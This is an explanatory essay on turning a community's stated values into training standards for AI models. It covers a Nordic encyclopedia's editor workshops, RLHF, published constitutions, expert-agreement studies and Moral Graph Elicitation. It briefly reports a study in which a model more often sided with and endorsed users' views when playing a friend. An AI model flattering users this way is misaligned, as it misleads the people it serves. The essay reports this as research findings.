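# Using elicited community values as training objectives for AI systems

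## What does it mean to train an AI system on a community's values?

In spring 2026, four senior editors at a Nordic online encyclopedia worked out how a chatbot that draws on their articles should write. They wanted it to answer as they would, giving the main point first, placing facts in their time and region, and not talking down to the reader. The editors ended up with five values and twelve concrete rules (Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues, *Editorial Alignment*, 2026).

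Training an AI system on a community's values means writing down what members say about good work and using that document to change how a model responds. The community may be a profession, a town, a country or the users of a service. This is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend.

Training an AI system on a community's values starts with value statements, sentences in which people say what a good response should do, avoid or care about. The group turns these statements into a standard, the written document that will govern or grade the model's behaviour. For example, one editor remarked that things get difficult "as soon as you start addressing the reader directly", and the group turned this into a rule against addressing the reader directly. People then put the standard into a form that training can use, either by writing example answers that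 obey it or by giving it to a judge, a language model that checks whether a response meets it. The examples or the judge's verdicts supply a training objective, the quantity that training pushes the model to increase. After training, people check the model's behaviour against the standard.

Something can be lost at every link in the chain. An editor may leave out what matters most, because much professional skill is tacit knowledge, which people use reliably but cannot fully put into words. A judge may read "neutral tone" in a way no editor would. The encyclopedia's own standard did not go through the whole chain. The project team applied its most pressing parts mainly by arranging the text the model receives with each question and by forcing answers into a set format, and they describe no training on it.

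### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, they lower the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to that token. Most of the computation happens at this stage, according to Binghamton University's *How AI Actually Works*, and nobody labels any of the text as good or bad. The resulting model can continue a legal brief or a conspiracy theorist's blog equally well, and has no particular tendency to help anyone.

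Fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic as pretraining but replaces the web crawl with a small, curated set of demonstrations, each pairing a prompt with a good answer. Human annotators write these demonstrations, according to the University of New Mexico's explanation of the method.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own response instead of copying an example. A person or program gives the response a score, called the reward, and training shifts the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. Developers fit a second model to those picks. It gives each response a number *r*, and the predicted chance that an annotator picks A over B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). If A's number is one point higher than B's, the predicted chance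 is about 73%, and if it is two points higher, about 88%. Developers then train the language model to write responses with a higher *r*, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

A community's values mostly enter a model during post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining. According to a technical guide from O'Reilly, a wrong answer about history probably comes from the pretraining data, whereas correct information in a condescending tone is a post-training problem. Post-training should therefore be able to teach a model a rule such as "Do not talk down to the reader."

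### A preference and the reason behind it

Suppose an editor compares two answers about a regional dialect and picks the second, which is shorter, defines its terms and avoids the word "you". The preference data record only that the second answer was judged better than the first. A reward fitted to thousands of such picks may therefore track length, even though the editors were not choosing answers for their length. A stated value includes the reason for the choice, such as that a newcomer to the subject can follow the second answer.

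*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) argues that written standards are attractive mainly because people can read, cite and dispute them. Methods that learn from comparisons leave the values unstated and inherit the biases of whoever did the comparing. Enni and colleagues add that people who only supply preferences become a source of data for developers to interpret, while people who write down and argue over principles can contest the result later.

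The research literature has mostly worked with preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment published between 2016 and 2024. By their reading 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values, 82% let preferences stand in for values (9% start from principles), and 91% name no specific group of people whose values the model should follow. I would not lean on the exact percentages. <br>

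The sample started with papers citing four well-known works, most of them about learning from human feedback, so it was likely to tilt towards preferences. Agreement between annotators was also modest. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.22. The counts are so lopsided that the broad picture probably holds despite both problems.

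Enni and colleagues argue that practitioners who describe their standards in the abstract tend to recite official policy or rationalise. Choosing between two real texts can reveal knowledge that they could not have put into words. Much of the skill in eliciting values is therefore in getting both people's preferences and their reasons, by having them judge real material and then explain their choices.

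### What a standard looks like, and where it enters

A constitution is a standard written for use in training. It is made of principles, which are general sentences meant to apply across many situations. One principle in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, an early list of principles for its Claude models, favours the response with the fewest unsupported assumptions about the user. The encyclopedia's editors arrived at nearly the same rule for their readers.

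A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, often written for one prompt, and a response either meets or fails each criterion. For a question about the Kalmar Union, an encyclopedia's rubric might give three points for dating the union in the opening paragraph, two for naming its member kingdoms and one for not addressing the reader. An answer that meets the first two criteria but addresses the reader as "you" scores five out of six. Because the criteria are this specific, the next question needs another rubric.

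Example answers, the third form, can convey a tone that no rule quite captures. But they have the same problem as preferences, because it is unclear from an example which of its features mattered.

A standard in any of these forms can guide a model without training. An operator can place it in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the standard works only while it is in the prompt, and the editors can change a rule the same day. Training changes the parameters, so the effect can persist without the standard in the prompt, but revising the standard means training again. For example, *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that late in 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long account of its own values that was not in its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation.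 Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. The full version runs to over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the published system prompt.

People can also use a standard only to score a model's responses, without changing the model. Results from one use may not hold for another. If a chatbot obeys a rule in its prompt, the model can follow the rule when told to, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem of what training on the rule would do.

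### From PALMS to published constitutions

In early work on written values, researchers chose the values themselves rather than consulting a community. For *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) at OpenAI chose eight sensitive topics and wrote a position on each. Their position on human characteristics, for example, was that the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. They wrote 80 questions, 70 on broad subjects and 10 on topics where the model had done badly ("What makes a person beautiful?"). A professional writer wrote answers of 40 to 340 words, and the researchers checked them against the positions. They then fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, on these questions and answers. The versions ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

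To test whether good prose alone would improve the models, the researchers also trained control versions on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia. Three evaluators, who did not know which model had written each answer, rated the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they fit the written position. The values-targeted models did better in every category, and the largest models gained most. On automatic toxicity scores, the controls fell between the original and the values-targeted models, which suggests that good writing explains part of the improvement. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no similar question among the 80 used in training, so the models were not just repeating answers they had been trained on. Most capability scores stayed within 1% of the original model's.

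These results show that a small set of examples can move a model towards a written position. They cannot show that anyone besides the two researchers held that position, and the researchers say they worked from a US perspective. They also suspect that fine-tuning drew out behaviour already present in GPT-3's pretraining text, and warn that the method may struggle with cultures underrepresented in such text. It may also struggle with a trade whose standards rarely appear in print.

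Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. Before then, its contractors compared pairs of responses. This work exposed them to disturbing text, and they could not keep up as responses grew longer and more numerous. In Constitutional AI, a model revises its own answers using written principles, then trains on an AI's choices between answers. Anthropic reports that it used no human data on harmlessness to train the model.

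The early Claude list had 58 principles. Eight drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, four on Apple's terms of service and eleven on the rules that DeepMind wrote for its Sparrow chatbot. Four were meant to encourage attention to non-Western perspectives, and the remaining 31 came from Anthropic's own research. The principles rarely covered professional work, and those that mentioned medicine, law or finance mostly steered the model away from giving advice. PALMS also steered its model away from diagnosis. Keeping a model out of a clinician's work requires much less knowledge of that work than describing how to do it well.

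Outsiders gradually became involved. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about a thousand Americans to help draft principles in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. OpenAI ran pilot studies in which roughly 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules; according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, the studies led to some changes but were not yet representative. Beltoft and colleagues want citizens to draft and keep revising a constitution for a Danish national model, but have so far tested this process only in simulation.

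Leading developers now publish documents that look quite different from the early lists. According to McMullan and Frazier in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (2026), only Anthropic and OpenAI publish stand-alone documents that specify values for training. Anthropic's current constitution, released in January 2026, mostly explains its reasons and relies on the model's judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith compare this to the trust people place in experienced senior professionals. They want Claude to speak frankly and offer the knowledge of a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser. Azar reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) that Anthropic uses the text to generate training data and rank responses.

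In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, under five headings. A model should do what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and show care. Care includes following relevant professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). No general document can spell out those norms for every profession, so somebody has to supply them.

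### Whose values

Developers' own employees still write most of these documents, as Frazier observes in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism* (2026). A developer who looks beyond its staff can consult the general public, which has an obvious claim to a say on matters that affect everyone, such as how a model should handle politics. It can consult the people a particular system affects, such as patients, pupils or readers. Beltoft and colleagues emphasise this group because, following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, they hold that a norm is legitimate only if everyone it affects could agree to it in free discussion. A developer can also consult experienced practitioners, whose judgement rests on years of work in their field.

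Enni and colleagues chose editors because they are professionally responsible for what the encyclopedia publishes, and because the chatbot threatens their role most directly. They cite as precedent early Scandinavian design projects that involved typesetters when new technology reached newspapers. They concede that those projects largely left out readers.

The choice affects what ends up in the standard. The encyclopedia's editors were willing to demand some effort from readers, and would rather lose a few than give up the formal tone. Management cared at least as much about reaching younger and less educated people, and was more willing to loosen the style. Management also owns the project and can override the editors' document. Young people make up much of the platform's audience, but neither workshop included any of them, so none could say whether they mind being addressed as "you".

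## Why ask experienced people, and how far do they agree?

The encyclopedia's editors had a claim to write its standard because they are responsible for what it publishes. Another argument for asking editors, nurses or lawyers is that years of work have taught them to notice things other people miss. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied whether experience has this effect, and they have found that it depends heavily on the kind of work.

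### When experience produces good judgement

Nurses in neonatal intensive care could pick out infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Researchers questioned them about particular incidents and worked out which signs they relied on. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

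Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, use these nurses as an example of genuine skill. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how professional intuition fails, and Klein much of his studying firefighters and others whose intuition works. Although they expected to disagree, they mostly agreed.

Kahneman and Klein treat intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation matches a pattern in memory and brings the answer to mind. This works only if the environment contains reliable cues and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Burning buildings tend to show signs before they collapse, and a commander who has attended many fires can learn these signs. Public information about a company offers no comparable cues to its future share price, because the price already reflects that information. People can also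 learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. He did not wash his hands, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

An expert's confidence does not settle the matter, because people can feel just as sure of a bad intuition as of a skilled one.

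Shanteau (*Competence in experts*, 1992) had already argued that competence depends on the task as well as the expert. In the evidence Shanteau reviewed, livestock judges, test pilots and accountants performed well, while stockbrokers, court judges and psychiatrists performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors were expert in some of their activities but not in others. Kahneman and Klein think this unevenness is typical. An auditor may be good at assessing accounts receivable but bad at spotting signs of fraud. A developer should therefore ask what a practitioner has had the chance to learn, not just how long they have worked.

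### Simple rules that beat experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas were more accurate in 63 of these studies and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65. More experienced judges did no better against the formulas.

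Kahneman and Klein do not read this as proof of incompetence, because most of the outcomes were hard for anyone to predict and the formulas were often wrong too. Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency. In a 1970 experiment, Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he built a formula that weighted the test's 11 scales as that clinician did. The formulas added no other information, but they applied those weights the same way every time, and on new cases they were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied.

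Goldberg's result is a good argument for writing down practitioners' standards, since practitioners may know what matters and still apply that knowledge inconsistently. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar lesson from this research, and reports agreement of 0.69 to 0.83 (where 1 is perfect) between experts who applied written standards to AI news answers. But Goldberg inferred his formulas from the clinicians' decisions, and a standard that people dictate from memory may leave out the factors that drove those decisions.

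### Does this apply to values?

All of these studies checked judgments against an outcome, such as whether an infant had an infection. No such outcome can show that an encyclopedia should not talk down to its readers, so neither the nurses' success nor the clinicians' failure applies directly to judgments about values.

Some of it carries over indirectly, because value statements often rest on forecasts. The encyclopedia's editors were willing to lose some readers to keep their formal tone. A simple trial may well estimate how many readers a looser tone would win better than the editors' hunch, but it can't settle whether formality is worth the loss, because that is a question of value.

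Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals such as psychotherapists may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, but only late, sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term failures. A therapist's judgement that a reply will calm someone tonight therefore deserves more trust than their judgement that it will help the person recover.

For the values themselves, *Context Matters in Expert Performance* describes a substitute for accuracy that Weiss and Shanteau proposed in 2014. On their view, an expert treats similar problems alike and dissimilar problems differently. Researchers can test this without knowing the right answer. It is a weak requirement, though, because a person can apply an odd standard with perfect consistency.

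Agreement between practitioners is a further check. If they cannot agree when judging actual responses, it is unclear whose standard a model would learn. Agreement does not prove a standard right, though, because colleagues can share a prejudice.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses that four language models gave to invented messages about problems such as psychosis, self-harm and addiction. The psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy, likelihood of harm, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the response conveyed the limits of an AI system. They had a written description of every score and first spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences.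 They did not know which model had written each response.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. This is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses:

ICC = V(responses) / [V(responses) + V(raters) + V(residual)]

V(raters) is the variation due to some raters being stricter overall than others. V(residual) is everything else, such as slips and personal reactions to particular responses. If the raters agreed on the score for every response, and the scores varied between responses, the ICC would be 1. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

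Agreement among the psychiatrists ranged from 0.09 for boundaries to 0.30 for active listening. With all factors pooled it was 0.27, so nearly three-quarters of the variation in ratings came from disagreement between raters and error.

The raters disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about most other topics. Ratings of a response differed from their mean by an average of 0.60 points when the danger was encouraging suicide, 0.57 when it was self-harm, and 0.46 when it was punishing behaviour linked to ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most contested material, although their results show slightly more disagreement about hallucinations than about suicide (0.602 against 0.598). The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small on a five-point scale.

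The largest gap was on boundaries, where one psychiatrist, Expert A, gave an average score of 3.82 and another, Expert C, gave 2.13. In a later interview, Expert C reported giving high scores only to responses that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Few responses did, and Expert C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. Expert A thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not pose as therapy.

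Jafari and colleagues conclude that each psychiatrist followed a coherent clinical philosophy. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed those that could not. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make them close the chat. Expert C stressed culture and circumstances, and thought a model has to be explicit about what it is because it has no way to determine how isolated users are or whom they can consult. If so, more practice with the rubric would not produce agreement, because at least one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible view of good care.

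The evidence for this is fairly strong on boundaries, because Expert C's stated rule accounts for Expert C's scores, but it is weaker elsewhere. Nobody rated the same response twice, so the researchers cannot tell how often a psychiatrist would have disagreed with their own earlier score. The interviews came after the ratings, and people are often poor at explaining their own judgements.

The harm scores are also unclear. Jafari and colleagues present Expert C as consistently severe, giving low marks for quality and high marks for harm. But by their description of the method, 5 is the best score on every factor. If the psychiatrists used the scale that way, Expert C's high marks for harm meant that Expert C considered the responses safe.

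A narrower question might also remove some of the disagreement. Experts A and C could both check whether a response states that it comes from an AI, even if they disagree about how much that matters. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts annotate 200 conversations in which one person supports another. Agreement was moderate to good overall, with a median weighted kappa of 0.58 (the weighting gives partial credit for near misses). The experts agreed more when they could point to specific words in the text. Weighted kappa was 0.77 for how much practical advice a reply contained, but only 0.29 for whether the reply communicated an understanding of the other person's experiences and feelings.

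### What averaging can and cannot fix

Developers usually deal with disagreement between raters by averaging their ratings. A Japanese study, *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), gives an idea of how much this can achieve. Fifteen counselling experts, 11 of whom had at least ten years' experience, rated 18 Japanese-language counselling sessions in which AI systems played both counsellor and client. They used five scales, four of which came from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out clients' own reasons for change.

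| Study | Scale | ICC, one rater | ICC, panel average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues (3 raters) | Boundaries | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| | Empathy | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| | Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Kiuchi and colleagues (15 raters) | Empathy | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| | Cultivating change talk | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| | Partnership | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| | Overall quality | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| | Softening sustain talk | 0.03 | 0.30 |

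One at a time, the counsellors were no more reliable than the psychiatrists. Their averages look much better mainly because there were more of them. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the effect. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability

*R* = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For the counsellors' empathy ratings, *r* is 0.20 and *k* is 15, so *R* = 3.0 / 3.8 = 0.79. But only 8 to 10 counsellors rated each session. With nine raters, *R* = 1.8 / 2.6 = 0.69, which is probably closer to the reliability of the averages the researchers used. By the same formula, it would take 42 psychiatrists to raise the reliability of the boundaries score to 0.80.

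The formula treats every departure from the shared opinion as an independent error, as when one counsellor is tired or another misreads a line. Averaging over *k* raters divides the variance of one rater's error by *k*, so the errors largely cancel when there are many raters.

Averaging ratings does not resolve a disagreement of principle. Suppose half of all psychiatrists would rate a response 4 because it refers the user to a professional, and the other half would rate it 2 because it doesn't mention that it comes from an AI. A large panel's average would be close to 3, and so would a second large panel's, even though no psychiatrist would rate the response 3.

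Averaging experts' ratings can have odd effects on training, because a model learns from the differences between scores. In an invented example, two experts rate a response with and without a reminder that it comes from an AI. Expert A does not mind either way and gives both versions 4. Expert C gives 4 with the reminder and 2 without it. The averages are 4 and 3, so a model trained on them learns to add the reminder, as Expert C prefers, although nobody chose that rule. If an Expert B finds the reminder cold and gives 2 with it and 4 without, both versions average 3.3. The model then learns no preference between them, even though two of the three experts have firm views.

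Jafari and colleagues therefore call averaging the experts' ratings a policy choice. They suggest that experts state their clinical framework before they start rating, so that developers can keep ratings from different frameworks separate.

So the counsellors' high panel figures do not show that they shared a philosophy, because a panel split into two camps could produce the same numbers. A low figure does not prove that people are divided, either. Softening sustain talk means responding well when a client argues for staying as they are, and the simulated clients hardly ever did. The counsellors therefore had little to distinguish one session from another on this scale, which alone pushes the ICC towards zero. Asking the same people to rate the same responses twice would help to separate careless ratings from principled disagreement, because a principled rater will mostly repeat the score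 and a careless one will change it.

An AI judge can score consistently and still disagree with experienced counsellors. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the AI judges in the Japanese study, scored every session three times. Its marks for overall quality were quite stable (an ICC of 0.82), but they averaged 1.17 points higher than the counsellors'. Kiuchi and colleagues report that the AI judges often rewarded respectful wording and quick progress towards a plan, where the counsellors saw premature advice and shallow reflection.

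### Experts, users and members of a community

Experts are expensive, so a developer might prefer to ask ordinary users which responses they like, but this could miss differences in how a model gives emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer nearly 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. It answered each post once as a friend, once as a therapist and once without an assigned role. The model endorsed the user's view of events more often as a friend, for example by agreeing with their judgement of another person, and did more to offer a different interpretation as a therapist. Yet the 94 American adults who rated a sample of 90 responses found the two roles about equally helpful, at 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4.

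The lay raters also missed much of the endorsement when the researchers asked them to look for it. Two clinically trained annotators coded 60 of the responses. Where both marked an instance of endorsement, a majority of the lay raters caught it in 18 of 30 cases (60%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). They caught 86% of the instances of soothing. A reward fitted to these people's preferences would do little to reduce a model's tendency to side with users.

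The annotators were asked to mark behaviours, so the results don't show whether they would have preferred the therapist's answers. Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement can be right, as when others really have treated the user unfairly. The annotators also agreed with each other less about endorsement (a weighted kappa of 0.40) than about soothing (0.80). They came from a university counselling programme, so the comparison is more about clinical training than long experience. The results are a good reason to have trained people look for endorsement, but how much of it users should get is a separate question, and users should have a say in it.

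Community membership also has limits as a qualification. Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Knowing Is Not Telling*, studied how models describe nine ethnic communities that live on both sides of China's southwestern border. GPT-5.1 presented the community as belonging to a single country in 10% of its English answers, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 63% of its Chinese answers. To score the answers, the researchers recruited one annotator for each community, at first accepting either membership of the community or training in ethnology. They found that members could know their own local practices well without knowing the historical and linguistic ties across the border, which the answers tended to leave out. They then required annotators to have both membership and training.

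Belonging to a community, like other kinds of experience, teaches what daily life gives a person the chance to learn. Sun and colleagues had only one annotator for each community, so whether two people with both qualifications would have agreed is unknown. The annotators scored answers using a reference sheet that the lead author had compiled, and the reported ICC of 0.75 compares them with an AI judge.

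## How are values drawn out of people who know the work?

An experienced editor can see within seconds that an answer is wrong for an encyclopedia. If asked beforehand what would make an answer wrong, the same editor will probably quote the style guide or give a reason that sounds sensible but plays little part in their editing. In the 1960s the philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit and observed that people know more than they can tell. For example, they can pick a friend's face out of a crowd without being able to say how.

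Donald Schön, who studied architects, therapists and other professionals, argued in 1983 that most of their skill is in doing the work rather than in looking up rules and applying them. They tend to stop and reflect only when something surprises them. Enni and colleagues draw on both writers, and add that no single editor holds all of this knowledge. Coworkers build it up together, and it changes as the staff and the work change. An interviewer who questions editors one at a time may therefore miss standards that come out only when they compare their reactions.

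### Questions about a single case

Psychologists study how skilled people make decisions with a family of methods called cognitive task analysis. Its best-known interview, the critical decision method, came out of Gary Klein's work with firefighters in the 1980s. The interviewer asks about one difficult incident rather than how the person decides in general, takes the person through it from start to finish, and then goes back over each point where they could have acted differently. The questions cover cues, such as what the person saw or heard just before acting, and comparisons, such as whether the situation resembled an earlier one or what a beginner would have missed. The interviewer then changes the facts and asks what the person would have done instead. Researchers used this method to get the neonatal nurses to name signs of infection that they could not at first describe.

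With an editor, the incident could be a single answer that the editor rewrote. The interviewer could ask which sentence made the editor stop, whether an article had gone wrong like this before, and whether the editor would have left the sentence alone if the reader were a historian. The what-if question is especially useful for writing a standard. If the editor would have left the sentence alone for a historian, the rule is about readers new to the subject, and the standard has to include that condition.

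No test can directly show whether an editor has given the real reason for a change, so the best available check is to give the editor another text and see whether the stated reason predicts the next edit.

### Two workshops at the encyclopedia

The Nordic encyclopedia project gave its editors texts to work on instead of asking them to remember incidents. It began in late 2025 with a workshop for four senior editors, who all help train new ones. They criticised the prototype chatbot, described what they would like instead and proposed next steps. They worried most that the chatbot might repeat source articles that were out of date or contradicted one another. They also thought its formal tone, which came from the articles, did not suit the site's many young and non-academic readers.

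The workshop ended with plans to filter articles by quality and age, and to restyle the answers for younger readers. Enni and colleagues could tell that the editors had a particular tone in mind, but nobody had managed to describe it in a way that would work without an editor checking every answer.

For the second workshop, in spring 2026, three of these editors returned and a new one joined them, so five took part in all. It had five stages:

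1. Before the session, each editor chose three of 20 real questions and answers from the prototype, and edited them as they would in their normal work.
2. The editors presented their changes. The group wrote down every value, practice or limit that the changes implied, even where these conflicted.
3. The group worked through the conflicts. Where they could not agree, they were to record which entry should take priority and when.
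4. The researchers showed the group four new answers with deliberately unsuitable tones. Every edit now had to rest on an entry in the list, and if no entry supported it, the group had to change the list.
5. The group ranked the entries by how much they mattered and how hard they would be to implement.

Most of the edits from the first stage concerned content and structure. One editor objected that an overview of a dialect never explained its central terms. Another found an answer about a form of neurodivergence accurate but too thin to counter common prejudices, and the group accepted that a better answer would have to be longer. When a user asked about train departures, the chatbot described the history and geography of the stations before saying that it was the wrong place to ask. The editors wanted the answer to start with that last point.

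For the fourth stage, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write answers as four characters: a plain-language assistant, a popular-science storyteller, a friendly peer for middle-school pupils, and a social-media personality who used emojis. The editors thought the answers contained about the right information but reacted strongly against the style, rejecting anything that seemed condescending or chatty, told a story, or guessed at what the reader knew.

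The finished standard has five values and twelve rules. The values are respecting the reader's time and attention, giving appropriate context, presenting the content so that people can learn from it, not talking down to the reader, and keeping a neutral, measured tone. Under eight of the rules, an answer should open with a summary paragraph, show how the system understood the question, define essential concepts, and keep complexity and jargon to a minimum. It should also place historical facts in time and place, follow the house style, take its examples only from the source articles, and leave fine detail until after the opening paragraph. The other four rules prohibit moral or emotional judgements, direct address, assumptions about the reader, and figurative or narrative language.

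### Why the wrong tone helped

At least three of the four prohibitions match what the editors disliked in the manufactured answers. Tone had come up in both workshops before then, but nobody had stated these rules.

This is likely because the prototype already wrote in the tone of the articles. Its answers gave the editors plenty to correct, but rarely broke a rule of style that all of them took for granted. The manufactured answers did break such rules, and so supplied the surprise that Schön thought necessary for reflection. The editors also had few complaints about the information in these answers, so whatever bothered them had to be the style. Using four different characters narrowed it down further, because an editor who dislikes both the emojis and the storytelling has to look for an objection that covers both. Finally, the editors had to justify every edit from the list, so they had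 to turn their gut reactions into written rules.

The exercise also changed what the editors seemed to want. In the first workshop they asked for a style that would suit younger readers, but they rejected several versions of it once they saw them. Enni and colleagues take this as a sign that the method drew out the editors' real values and not just socially desirable ones.

That may be right, but the researchers designed the characters to test the limits, and someone who has just read an answer full of emojis may set a stricter rule than usual. A milder example, such as a sober answer that says "you" once, would show whether the editors really want to ban direct address. The editors had also been discussing standards for some time before they saw the manufactured answers, and no other group did the exercise without those answers. So some of the new rules may have come from the extra discussion.

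The study is small, with five editors at one institution, and it applied its standard only to the prompt and the answer format. The researchers do not report whether the editors, or any readers, preferred the new answers.

The editors could influence the chatbot but not enforce their standard, because management can override it. Enni and colleagues admit that this leaves the editors in much the same position as people who only supply data. They suggest making the editors co-owners of the project, allowing changes to the standard only through a formal editorial process, and repeating the workshop regularly so that editors can check new answers against the standard.

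### Interviews by chatbot

Workshops like these take a lot of researchers' time, and nobody could hold one for every subject a model might discuss. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used a chatbot to interview people instead. In their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, each participant starts with a difficult question a user might ask. The trial used three: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework, and someone asks what weapons the 6 January rioters used.

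The participant first says how ChatGPT should respond. GPT-4 then asks what the participant pays attention to when making similar choices. If the participant offers a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asks what good thing it protects. It can also ask for a story from the participant's life or about someone they admire. These questions resemble those used in cognitive task analysis, although the story is often only loosely related to the case the model will face.

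GPT-4 turns the replies into a values card, a statement of a value with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. Klingefjord and colleagues follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may want a place that is open and that is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because it reflects what the person cares about in a friendship.

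The cards are more specific than single words such as "honesty". One person's card on honesty might be about matching claims to the evidence, and another's about speaking from the heart when it feels risky. But a specific card is not always usable. Under "Igniting Curiosity", a card from the parenting question, ChatGPT should attend to moments when the user's eyes light up, which a model that only reads text cannot do.

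Next, participants compare cards. Klingefjord and colleagues define a person as considering one value wiser than another in some context if learning to choose by it means they no longer need the other. Few people could apply this definition unaided, so GPT-4 writes a short story about someone who moves from one value to the other. In one story, a parent realises that the aim all along was a sense of achievement, and switches from trying to inspire discipline to trying to spark curiosity. Participants read three such stories and say whether the person in each became wiser.

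If enough participants agree, and few think the change runs the other way, the researchers draw an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. The cards and arrows together form the moral graph. To find the leading values in each context, the researchers use PageRank, the method that Google's founders invented to rank web pages. Its standard formula is

score(*v*) = (1 − *d*) / *N* + *d* × Σ score(*u*) / *L*(*u*)

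*N* is the number of values, the sum covers every value *u* with an arrow to *v*, *L*(*u*) is the number of arrows leaving *u*, and *d* is usually 0.85. Suppose people judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B. Simply counting arrows would tie B and C, since each receives one. PageRank gives C about 47% of the total score, B 34% and A 18%, because the judgement that B is wiser than A also raises C's score.

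### The trial with 500 Americans

The researchers recruited 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a values card. Together they produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. About 89% felt the process represented them well, and the same share thought their own value's place in the graph was fair. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), an earlier report on the trial, Republicans and Democrats who had supported different values often agreed that some third value was wiser than either.

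These opinions are about the process, since no participant had used a model that followed the graph. The institute itself expects satisfaction to fall once a graph has consequences that some people dislike.

The one interview that Klingefjord and colleagues publish in full gives some reason for caution. The participant opposed abortion on religious grounds, and GPT-4 drafted a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users keep to their religious beliefs. She objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card would not guide its conversations with all users, and she eventually accepted it, "but only with fellow Christians". The card doesn't include that condition, and the project aimed to build a single model for everyone, yet she may well be among the 89% who felt well represented.

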